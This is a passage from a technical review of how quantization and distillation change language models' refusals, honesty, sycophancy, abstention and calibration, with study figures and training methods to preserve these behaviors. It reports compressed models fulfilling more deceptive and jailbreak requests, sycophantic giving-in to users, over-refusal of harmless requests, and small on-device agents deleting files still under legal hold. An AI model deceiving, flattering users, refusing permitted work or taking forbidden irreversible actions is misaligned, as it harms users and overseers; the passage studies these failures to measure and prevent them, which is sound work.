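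Apart from Mansurov and colleagues, who don't emphasize their training method, these groups mainly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA probably didn't cause the losses. When Zhang and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights instead, its rate of unsafe answers was 19.8 percent, close to the 21.6 percent with LoRA. Model size may matter more. Their students with 12 to 14 billion parameters also got worse, but by 0.9 to 8.4 points, compared with 16.6 for Gemma-2-2B.

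None of these students was a quantized copy of its own teacher, and most trained on text or targets that differed from their own earlier behavior. QAD differs in both respects. The losses reported here therefore suggest a risk in distilling a small chat model on a public instruction set, but they are much weaker evidence about QAD.

Nobody appears to have varied the share of safety prompts while training on KL alone. Budathoki and colleagues changed the share of examples in the chat template but never added a harmful request, while Zhang and colleagues trained almost entirely on harmful requests. Real post-training sets fall between these extremes, with at most one safety example in a thousand. It is therefore unknown what share of harmful prompts, if any, a student trained only on its teacher's probabilities needs to keep its refusals.

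## Honesty, truthfulness and admitting ignorance after compression

Researchers have studied refusals in compressed models far more than honesty. Results on honesty are also harder to compare, because tests often combine truthfulness, honesty and abstention. A truthful model makes true statements. An honest model says what it believes (the answer it gives without pressure) even when someone presses it to say otherwise. A model that abstains declines to answer when it does not know. A model that has learned a myth as fact is honest but untruthful when it repeats the myth, and one that answers every question with "I don't know" gives no false answers.

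Common scores mix these abilities. Fu, Long and colleagues point out in *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) that a model could score 100 percent for truth on TruthfulQA by always replying "I have no comment", so evaluators also rate how informative the answers are. *UniComp* (2026), by von Rad, Cao and Geiger, combines misinformation, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) into one truthfulness score. A compressed model could become more sycophantic and hallucinate less without changing that score.

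### Stating facts

Knowledge of simple facts mostly survives 4-bit rounding. Fu and colleagues asked models to judge statements such as "The city of X is in country Y". Llama-3.1-8B was right 97.2 percent of the time at full precision, 95.1 percent with AWQ and 96.8 percent with GPTQ. But here too, the result sometimes depended on the rounding method. On pairs of statements joined by "and", Qwen2.5-14B fell from 91.8 to 73.7 percent with AWQ but scored 93.4 percent with GPTQ.

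Compressing Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits lowered the share of its written TruthfulQA answers that were true by less than one percentage point. One 2-bit copy gave true answers about as often as the original (59.7 against 60.1 percent) but gave informative answers much more often (44.2 against 27.5 percent), a considerable change in behavior that the truth score alone would not show.

Very small models can lose much more. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often models invented software package names. At 4 bits, the rate for a 0.5-billion-parameter model rose from 53.6 to 98.8 percent on one dataset. For a 7-billion-parameter model on another dataset, the rate fell from 34.0 to 10.2 percent.

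Factual recall also holds up fairly well in distillation. Von Rad and colleagues tested two students made by removing half of Llama-3.1-8B and then distilling from the original. The students kept 92 and 95 percent of the original's score on knowledge tests, but only 47 and 61 percent of its score on reasoning.

### Measuring honesty under pressure

Honesty is the hardest of the three to measure because a test needs two answers to the same question, one given without pressure and one given with it. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 neutral questions correctly and still gives 60 of those correct answers under pressure. Its compressed copy answers 75 correctly and still gives 50 under pressure. Both models change a third of their correct answers, so the copy has lost knowledge but is no more likely to lie. A test that counted only correct answers under pressure would show a fall from 60 to 50,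 which could be mistaken for an increase in lying.

The MASK benchmark is built around this comparison. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), it has more than 1,500 examples covering six kinds of situation, such as inventing statistics or defending an earlier falsehood. In most of them, the evaluator first elicits the model's belief and then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure. One kind supplies the facts in the prompt, so the evaluator doesn't need to ask about the model's belief separately.

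Uncompressed models' honesty scores leave plenty of room for compression to raise or lower them. For example, Llama-3.3-70B gave honest answers in 53.6 percent of MASK cases in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). No published study appears to have run MASK on both an original model and its quantized or distilled copy.

### Deceptive requests at 4 bits

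The most suggestive result on quantization comes from Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*. They tested Qwen3-4B and three quantized copies, with 300 items per test. The figures are percentages:

| Test | Original | 8-bit | AWQ | 4-bit (INT4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench, deceptive requests fulfilled | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| SORRY-Bench, unsafe requests fulfilled | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
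| TruthfulQA score | 51.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| Ordinary user requests answered successfully | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 |

The INT4 copy fulfilled 11 points more of the deceptive requests than the original did. If we treat the two sets of 300 replies as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.427\times0.573}{300}+\frac{0.537\times0.463}{300}}\approx 0.041$$

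The 95 percent interval is therefore 11 ± 8 points, or about 3 to 19. The true uncertainty is probably smaller because both models received the same prompts. The net change was 33 prompts. If, for instance, 61 changed to compliance and 28 changed the other way, the interval would be about 5 to 17 points.

However, Agnihotri and colleagues made 30 comparisons (ten tests on three copies), and the rise at INT4 was the largest change. By the independent-samples calculation, a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.7 percent of the time in a single comparison, but about 18 percent of the time in at least one of 30 independent comparisons. The rise is probably real, but it needs replication. The changes in the 8-bit and AWQ copies are well within sampling error.

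The difference in format between the two tests may explain why rounding appeared to damage honesty but not truthfulness. TruthfulQA used multiple choice, scored by the probability the model gave each option, while DeceptionBench used written replies labelled by another model. Results from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B show that a multiple-choice score can improve while written replies deteriorate. At INT4, its TruthfulQA score rose from 45.9 to 48.8 percent, even though 42 percent of its written replies to SORRY-Bench had become too repetitive to count as coherent.

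DeceptionBench, as Agnihotri and colleagues used it, also measures willingness to carry out a deceptive request and does not compare the model's answer with its belief. The result is therefore closer to a loss of refusals on a morally ambiguous kind of request than to a loss of honesty as MASK defines it.

### Lying on instruction and giving in to users

Fu and colleagues came closer to comparing what models represent as true with the answers they give. They put instructions to be honest, neutral or deceptive before the true-or-false questions, in 18 wordings. Deceptive instructions often made models give false answers, but this happened at full precision as well as at 4 and 2 bits, so rounding did not introduce the behavior. They also trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. In the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B and its AWQ copy,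 these classifiers were nearly always right, whatever the instruction, which shows that the rounded copy still represented the truth internally.

Sycophancy, here meaning giving up a correct answer because a user objects, is different from following an instruction to lie. The nearest paired test of it is a side check in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about the wording of such tests. The 4-bit and full-precision versions of Qwen3-4B gave matching initial answers on 39 of 40 sampled questions. Moving a formatting instruction from the user's objection to the original question lowered the rate of giving in by 7.8 points at 4 bits and 11.1 at full precision. That suggests the two versions respond similarly to the wording, but it doesn't show whether one gives in more often.

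Gupta and colleagues' main result is that models adopted the user's answer 14 to 50 points more often when the user's objection named a specific answer than when it did not. A comparison between the original model and its compressed copy could therefore easily go wrong unless both receive identical prompts. Gupta and colleagues also sampled 20 replies per question to detect models that adopt the user's answer only some of the time.

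Sycophancy can pass from teachers to students through harmless-looking data, much as other traits do. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) trained students to prefer one teacher's answers to another's. The students' sycophancy tracked the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates, although no single training example showed sycophantic agreement. Because this was preference training, the result doesn't show what happens when a student learns to match one teacher's probabilities.

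### How far the analogy with refusal goes

The concern that compression weakens honesty under pressure rests mainly on an analogy with refusal. The direct evidence comes from one rounded copy of one 4-billion-parameter model, which complied with deceptive requests more often than the original. There appears to be no direct evidence either way for students trained to match a teacher's probabilities, including QAD copies.

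The analogy with refusal is reasonable in some respects. Requests that tempt a model to lie are probably rare in transfer data, as harmful requests are. The opposite shifts in refusal that Kaya found at 4 bits also suggest that honesty could move in either direction. But a refusal often depends on the first few words of a reply, while a lie can depend on one factual word near the end.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, but dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent before post-training. If compression undid some post-training, a compressed model might refuse less but also give in to users less. Nobody seems to have tested this.

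### Admitting ignorance after learning from a reasoning teacher

There is more direct evidence on abstention, mostly from models trained to reason step by step. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), Kini, Reddy and colleagues compared three ways of making such models with ordinary chat models of similar size. They averaged the results over several models for each method, and all figures are percentages:

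| Measure | Chat baseline | Fine-tuned on written reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped replies, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Moral questions refused, neutral instructions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Questions about later events declined | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

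The last row covers events from August to December 2025, after every model's training data ended, so declining to answer was usually right. The distilled models declined a third as often as the chat baselines. Their toxicity stayed near the baseline, and they leaked less private information (5.1 against 22.4 percent when the prompt included examples of protecting it). But they refused far more of the moral questions, which they should have answered, so distillation made them less cautious on some tasks and more cautious on others.

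Average divergence would have predicted this pattern poorly. Kini and colleagues measured the KL divergence between whole replies from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and its chat baseline, and found 357 nats on the toxicity prompts and 12 on the questions about later events. Yet across the distilled models, toxicity changed little and abstention changed a lot. The comparison is rough because reply length affects the KL totals and the behavior scores are averages over several models.

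The comparison makes it hard to attribute the difference to distillation itself. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student started from a mathematics model, not the chat model used as its baseline, so some of the difference may predate distillation. DeepSeek also trained its students on the teacher's written reasoning rather than its output probabilities.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) had a cleaner baseline, comparing DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student with Llama-3.3-70B, the chat model it started from. The test used more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as ones with missing information or false premises. Across this pair and a similar pair of Qwen models, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 percent on average. The model used to judge the responses agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. Neither study tested DeepSeek-R1, the students'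 teacher, so we cannot tell whether the students copied R1's habit of answering or lost R1's ability to abstain.

Training to reason toward a definite answer is the more likely cause of the reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also reduced abstention in another model family, even though that training involved no teacher model. Letting the Qwen reasoning model think for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

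In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student correctly abstained on 16.9 percent of unanswerable questions. Adding guidance and ending its reasoning early raised that to 60.9 percent, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only one point. This suggests that the ability to spot an unanswerable question survives even when the model seldom acts on it.

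A student trained to match its teacher's probabilities can learn to abstain if the teacher abstains on the transfer data. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) used a copy of the student as the teacher and gave it a two-sentence instruction to abstain when appropriate. Training with reverse KL on a single unanswerable question was enough for the student to abstain without the instruction. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026), where 26.5 percent of the training questions were unanswerable, a Qwen3 student correctly abstained on 71.6 percent of unanswerable questions, more often than its strong teacher. A teacher that seldom abstains, or data with no questions that call for abstention, is therefore a greater risk to this behavior than probability matching itself.

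### Confidence after compression

A model can also signal ignorance by giving its answer a low probability. It is well calibrated if answers given with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time. Researchers usually sort answers into groups b by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

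Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in a group and n is the total. A student that matches its teacher imperfectly can learn to be confident without learning to be right as often. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher had 74.5 percent average confidence and 44.7 percent accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Its student had 48 percent confidence and 26.6 percent accuracy. The student inherited much of the teacher's overconfidence, although its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 21 points, compared with 30 for the teacher.

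A teacher with more information than the student can cause a similar problem. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a worked solution. The student learns the teacher's certainty but will not have that information when deployed. They conclude that this makes overconfidence worse, but their figures are more mixed. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on science questions rose from 89.7 to 97.2 percent, while its accuracy rose from 31.0 to 49.1 percent, so the gap between them shrank, as it did in all eight combinations of model, task and method in their main comparison.

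In one of those cases, however, confidence became almost useless for spotting errors. On tool-use tasks, the chance that a correct answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 39.6 to 8.5 percent. QAD avoids this cause because its teacher and student see the same prompt and start with nearly the same knowledge.

Rounding can also damage calibration. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model kept an average confidence of 68 percent at 4 bits while its accuracy fell from 49 to 35 percent, and its calibration error rose from 0.182 to 0.332. Larger models can be affected too. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a calibration error of 0.26 on a clinical task, compared with 0.15 for the original.

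This matters for systems that answer only when confidence exceeds a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a new threshold for each model at each precision. The error risk then stayed below the 10 percent target at 16, 8 and 4 bits, though the share of questions answered was more sensitive to rounding. Reusing the original model's threshold would not give the same assurance.

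## Training methods that aim to protect rare behaviors

A compressed model can lose a rare behavior for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The prompts that should trigger the behavior may be missing from the transfer data or too scarce to affect training. The student may make mistakes when its replies diverge from anything the teacher would write. Rounding may damage weights that refusals depend on. Sometimes a developer has to repair a released model without the data used to distill it.

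Some methods aim to preserve the original model's behavior, including its faults, by using that model as the training target. Others use a safer model, a written policy or a list of preferred answers, and so add behavior that the original may never have had. This can make the compressed model safer without making it a more faithful copy.

### Giving rare prompts more weight

We can write the distillation loss as a weighted sum over slices:

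$$L(\theta)=\sum_s w_s\,D_s(\theta),\qquad \sum_s w_s=1$$

Here D<sub>s</sub> is the average KL on slice s and w<sub>s</sub> is the slice's weight. By default, the weight is the slice's share of the transfer data. Developers can raise it by sampling the slice more often or by scaling up its loss.

If harmful requests got 5 percent of the weight instead of 0.1 percent, a dataset of a million replies would have about 50,000 replies to harmful requests instead of 1,000, and about 5 percent fewer replies to other requests. If only 2,000 safety examples were available, roughly what Nemotron Nano 2 had, each would have to appear 25 times to reach 50,000, so the student might memorize those requests instead of learning a general rule. In the earlier example, where the student refused 60 percent of harmful requests and its teacher 98 percent, the lost refusals would make up nearly 2 percent of the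 average KL instead of 0.035 percent.

A worst-slice objective goes further and minimizes the KL on whichever slice has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_s\,D_s(\theta)$$

The usual method, group distributionally robust optimization, measures every slice during training and keeps shifting weight toward the ones with the highest loss.

Extra weight on one slice has a cost when the student has too little capacity to match its teacher everywhere. As an invented illustration, suppose that harmful requests and all other prompts are equally hard, and that the KL on each is inversely proportional to the share of capacity the student devotes to it. Minimizing the weighted sum then divides capacity in proportion to the square roots of the weights:

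| Objective | Capacity for harmful requests (%) | KL on harmful requests (nats) | KL on other prompts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests weighted 0.1% | 3 | 0.126 | 0.0040 |
| Harmful requests weighted 5% | 19 | 0.021 | 0.0048 |
| Worst slice | 50 | 0.008 | 0.0078 |

A weight of 5 percent reduces the KL on harmful requests by five sixths and raises the KL on other prompts by 19 percent. The worst-slice objective nearly doubles the KL on other prompts. Real slices rely on much of the same knowledge, so the actual increases could be much smaller.

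Worst-slice training can also concentrate on the wrong slice. The lost refusals add 0.42 nats of KL at a single token, or only 0.0014 nats per token over a 300-token reply. A slice of poetry, where many next words are plausible, could easily have a higher KL and receive the extra weight. Over the first ten tokens, the same lost refusals add 0.042 nats per token, about ten times the overall average of 0.004, so it makes sense to define the slice by the token positions that determine whether the model refuses, as well as by the prompts.

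### A test on decisions that small models get wrong

In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that concentrates training on such decisions. They studied small models that receive a series of requests from a cloud model and decide whether to carry out irreversible actions, such as deleting a file. After a model correctly deleted a file whose legal hold had been lifted, it became more likely to delete a later file whose hold was still active. For Qwen3.5-4B, violations rose from 2 to 58 in 192 trials.

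Their training conversations each contained a restricted item and a similar item whose restriction had been lifted. The students learned to predict the written replies of a larger model that rarely made this mistake, with the loss on only four decisions per conversation. Tian and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. The figures are percentages of trials without a violation:

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.2 8B |
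|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 79.3 | 81.8 |
| Full method | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Without the similar, unrestricted item | 93.8 | 97.7 | 42.1 |
| With a teacher that often makes the mistake | 36.5 | 36.5 | 38.5 |
| Loss on every reply | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Concentrating the loss protected the students as well as training on every reply did, and it took less than a quarter of the time. Including the right pairs of cases made a large difference to safety. The students still acted on the unrestricted items at least as often as before, so they did not become safe by refusing everything. Any losses stayed within the limits Tian and colleagues had set in advance, which were 5 points on XSTest and 4 points on a general knowledge test.

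This method uses written text to teach students a larger model's decisions, which the students had never made reliably. It does not show how reweighting would affect a student that learns its teacher's full probabilities.

### On-policy distillation from a safer teacher

Giving the teacher's replies extra weight cannot correct every error. For example, the student may begin its reply to a harmful request with "Sure". A teacher that always refuses never starts a reply this way, so its text contains no example of how to recover. On-policy distillation can correct the error, but only if the teacher would itself move toward a refusal after "Sure".

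*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares on-policy and off-policy distillation from the same teacher. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had safety material throughout its pretraining data, where its developers had rewritten risky web pages as safe explanations, refusals or educational articles. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, had ordinary pretraining. Every version of the student was also trained on written answers to ordinary and harmful instructions.

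The table shows the average attack success rate on four tests, before and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. Utility is average accuracy on four general tests before that fine-tuning. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| Student without a teacher | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
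| Student, off-policy | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| Student, on-policy | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |
| Student, on-policy, teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |

The on-policy and off-policy students were almost equally safe before fine-tuning. Afterward, the on-policy student complied with a third as many harmful requests as the off-policy student. On-policy distillation gave no lasting benefit when the teacher was conventionally trained rather than safety-pretrained.

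The on-policy student was trained with reverse KL and the off-policy student with forward KL, so the KL direction, and not only the on-policy text, could explain part of the difference between them. The main results also include no test of over-refusal.

The protection was weaker when the student came from another model family or when the fine-tuning data included harmful examples. After the mathematics fine-tuning, a Llama-3-8B student complied with 11.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 16.7 percent for the same model without a teacher. When a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the SmolLM2 student complied with 51.0 percent of requests on a separate test, compared with 57.4 percent without a teacher. When a fifth or more of the data was harmful, having a teacher no longer reduced compliance.

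This kind of training is attractive for compression because it could produce a student model that keeps refusing after later changes to its weights. Quantization also changes the weights, by rounding them, but Shang and colleagues leave it to future work.

### Using the student's own model as the safer teacher

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* used a copy of the student, prompted to be safer, as the teacher. Two other 2026 methods take the same approach, and neither needs a separate safety-trained model.

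*SafeSteer* makes its teacher by adding a "refusal direction" to the model's internal activations. The resulting teacher refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. To keep the student from learning this, the method trains on only 100 harmful prompts and applies the reverse KL loss to only 50 tokens associated with refusing:

$$L=\sum_{v\in S}Q(v)\,\ln\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}$$

S is the set of 50 tokens. The method does not renormalize the probabilities, so this sum is not a true KL divergence. Each term is smallest when the student's probability Q(v) equals P(v)/e, about 37 percent of the teacher's. The loss therefore pushes an insufficiently cautious student toward refusing, but minimizing it does not make the student match the teacher exactly.

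| Model | Attack success before (%) | After (%) | Average capability score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 | 0.91 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 | 1.48 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 | 4.06 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 | 3.54 | 63.6 | 63.2 |

Attack success fell by about two thirds in the Qwen models but only slightly in Llama-3-8B. None of the main tests measured over-refusal, an important omission because the teacher refuses everything. The closest evidence comes from a test of ordinary instructions, on which Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against a weaker model fell only from 96.0 to 94.0 percent.

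Training on the wrong tokens can badly damage refusals. When the researchers used text from the unmodified Llama-3-8B to choose the 50 tokens, they got mostly paragraph breaks. After training on those tokens, the model complied with 75 percent of requests on one jailbreak test, up from 1 percent originally.

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a written safety policy. Another language model uses the policy to write requests that would violate it. The method keeps the requests on which the policy changes the model's answer most, measured by how much more probability the student assigns to its own answer than to the teacher's. The student then trains on-policy with reverse KL, without seeing the written policy.

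In this table, a higher XSTest score appears to mean fewer needless refusals, and utility is the average score on three knowledge and reasoning tests:

| Model | Attack success (%) | XSTest | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 19.3 | 92.0 | 24.7 |
| With the policy in its prompt | 8.2 | 68.8 | 25.1 |
| After training | 4.7 | 90.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.5 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
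| With the policy in its prompt | 19.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| After training | 7.0 | 88.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 23.9 | 96.4 | 51.8 |
| With the policy in its prompt | 7.5 | 82.4 | 50.3 |
| After training | 3.0 | 90.4 | 52.1 |

Training greatly improved safety without reducing utility, but XSTest scores fell by 2 to 6 points. Fine-tuning on written safe answers lowered them by about 13 to 19 points.

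Shang and colleagues argue that a student trained this way cannot be safer than its teacher, the model with the policy in its prompt. These results contradict that, since every student was safer than its teacher. The students also refused fewer harmless requests, probably because they trained only on harmful ones and had little opportunity to learn their teacher's excessive caution about harmless ones.

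On-policy distillation can also preserve existing behavior. Guo and colleagues used an original model as the teacher for a damaged copy of it and brought the copy's compliance rates back close to the original's. A developer compressing a model that already refuses well could likewise use the original as the teacher on harmful prompts, without choosing a new refusal policy.

### Keeping important weights at full precision

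Critical weight protection tries to prevent rounding damage by leaving the weights that matter most for safety at 16 bits. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* scores each weight by how strongly it affects safety examples compared with ordinary ones:

$$\text{score}(\theta_i)=I_{\text{safe}}(\theta_i)-\beta\,I_{\text{general}}(\theta_i)$$

I is the average squared derivative of the loss with respect to the weight, and β sets how much a weight's importance for ordinary tasks lowers its score. The method adds a similar score for fairness, leaves the highest-scoring weights unrounded and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

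In the main experiments, 60 percent of the weights stayed at 16 bits and the rest were stored at 4. That averages 11.2 bits per weight (0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4), so the copy takes up about 70 percent of the original's space, compared with roughly a quarter for an ordinary 4-bit copy. Keeping only 20 percent of the weights at 16 bits would lower the average to 6.4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B compressed to that level still gave fewer harmful replies than the original on two English tests, but accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5 to 73.8 percent.

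The results for Llama-3.1-8B with 60 percent protected are a clear case of a copy becoming safer but less faithful:

| Test | Original (%) | AWQ (%) | AWQ with protected weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests, English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Safe replies, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Safe replies, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Harmful replies, Do-Not-Answer test | 6.1 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

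The unprotected copy is closer to the original than the protected one on every row. It is unclear why leaving more of the original's weights untouched would move the copy so far from the original's behavior. Part of the gain in Korean and Arabic may come from fewer irrelevant or nonsensical replies, which the study counted separately from safe ones. The other two models gained much less in those languages, between 4 and 9 points.

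In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a different importance score and got a more faithful copy. They kept safety-critical weights of Llama-2-7B at 16 bits and tested the model under six sampling settings chosen to weaken refusals. The original model complied with 18 to 30 percent of harmful requests under these settings. The plain AWQ copy's rate was 4.5 to 17.3 points higher. The protected copy's rate stayed within 1.3 points of the original's, so protection largely prevented the damage from rounding but left the model about as vulnerable to these settings as the original.

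### Training the rounded copy to prefer the original's answers

The main version of *Q-resafe* trains a copy after rounding. For each prompt, the original and the rounded copy both write an answer, and the method labels the original's answer as the better one. It then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones:

$$L=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{Q(y^+)}{Q_0(y^+)}-\beta\ln\frac{Q(y^-)}{Q_0(y^-)}\right)$$

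Here y⁺ is the original model's answer and y⁻ is the rounded copy's answer. Q₀ is the copy before this training, and Q is the copy during it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. By default, the method updates only the 60 percent of weights that seem most important for safety.

One 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B complied with 42.2 percent of harmful requests before this training and 1.8 percent afterwards, compared with 0.3 percent for the original. The training prompts were ordinary conversations, which supports the view that data unrelated to safety can repair refusals in a quantized model. The repair was less complete at lower precision, leaving compliance at 5.9 percent with 3 bits and 12.4 percent with 2 bits.

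Selecting which weights to update mainly saved time. Updating all of them gave a compliance rate of 1.6 percent in 2.1 GPU hours, while updating 60 percent gave 1.8 percent in 1.2 hours. Updating only 20 percent raised the rate to 13.9 percent. In a separate comparison, ordinary DPO without selection was as safe as *Q-resafe*, but fine-tuning on written answers was much less safe.

The aim is to preserve the original's behavior, but the DPO loss does not measure how closely the copy matches it. The loss keeps falling as the copy favors the original's answers more strongly, even when the copy already gives them higher probability than the original does. The DPO-trained copy scored 7.1 on a conversation test where the original scored 6.65, so it evidently differed from the original in other respects. Chen and colleagues did not include over-refusal in their main tests.

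### Matching internal activations

The drift that Tu and colleagues found in QAD copies suggests another safeguard, which is to match the teacher's internal activations as well as its outputs. They use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same tokens similarly in their internal spaces. If X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per token and the average row subtracted, then

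$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|}$$

where the vertical bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 when the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. Their training loss adds a penalty for low similarity in each layer, scaled automatically to match the size of the output loss. The penalty added 0.5 percent to training time and 7 percent to peak memory use.

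Besides Nemotron 3 Nano, they tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Last-layer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 1.00 |
| Rounded only | 62.9 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 0.99 |
| QAD | 68.5 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 0.86 |
| QAD with CKA | 72.3 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 0.97 |

Matching activations recovered more of the lost accuracy than matching outputs alone. But high similarity doesn't guarantee good performance, since the copy with rounding alone had a similarity of 0.99 and the worst scores.

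This method tries to preserve the original model, and it might help with prompts missing from the transfer data. If the student processes ordinary text as its teacher does, it has fewer ways to behave differently on other prompts. However, CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most on the training text. Activations on ordinary text may vary little along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, so a student could lose that direction with almost no change in its CKA score. Tu and colleagues did not test refusals or honesty.

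### Repairing a model after release

Someone who wants to repair a released student often cannot repeat the distillation, because its developer has not published the transfer data. Shubham and colleagues therefore use three substitutes: a small set of good and bad answers, public text in place of the missing data, and a limit on how far the weights can move. They make one approximate step:

$$\theta'=\theta-\beta\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pref}}(\theta)$$

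The gradient of L<sub>pref</sub> gives the direction that favors good answers over bad ones. The matrix G measures how strongly each change to the weights would alter the model's predictions on the public text, and its inverse shrinks the changes that would alter them most. For example, if λ is 1, the step shrinks by a factor of 101 in a direction where G is 100 but only by a factor of 2 where G is 1. The constant β sets the size of the step.

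The repaired students were GPT-2 models with 120 to 760 million parameters and Qwen models with 200 million to 1.2 billion. Repair lowered the log-odds of bad answers against good ones on held-out questions, by 5.3 to 8.6 percent on ethics questions and 1.6 to 6.1 percent on TruthfulQA. Perplexity rose by at most 1.6 percent and in some cases fell slightly.

The percentages are hard to interpret because they describe changes in a logarithm. The largest gain, 8.55 percent, was a change from −3.51 to −3.81, which cuts the odds of the bad answer by about a quarter. In the best Qwen result on TruthfulQA, the log-odds fell from 5.25 to 4.93. If the scale is natural log-odds, as it appears to be, the odds of a false answer were still about 138 to 1 after the repair, down from 191 to 1.

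These models are also far smaller than most chat models people use, and the tests compared prepared answers rather than answers the models wrote. The repair gives students the preferences in the answer set, whether or not the teacher shared them. Shubham and colleagues did not report the teachers' scores, so it is unclear whether the repaired students moved closer to their teachers.

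## How to test a compressed model for lost behaviors

None of these training methods guarantees what a compressed model keeps, so a developer still has to test the copy that people will use. A good test compares it with its original, one behavior at a time, on enough prompts to tell a real change from noise:

1. Name the behaviors to preserve, and decide in advance how large a loss would matter.
2. Build a slice of prompts for each behavior. For refusals, add harmless prompts that look dangerous.
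3. Run the original and the copy on identical prompts, with the same chat template, decoding settings and serving software.
4. Run a near-lossless copy, such as an 8-bit version of the original, on the same prompts to measure noise.
5. Label every reply, check some of the labels by hand, and test whether the changes favor one direction.

A separately trained student needs one more run, of the same model before distillation. Otherwise the developer cannot tell forgetting from failing to inherit.

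A test needs both harmful and harmless prompts because either set alone can mislead. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B refused 12.4 percent of harmless requests written like jailbreaks, while the original refused 21.0 percent. The copy also complied with 3.8 percentage points more of the harmful jailbreaks, so testing only harmless requests would have made it look better than the original. The increase in compliance was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but together the two changes suggest that the copy refuses less of everything.

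### The paired test

Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts for Llama-3.2-3B divide as follows:

| | 4-bit copy complied | 4-bit copy did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 |

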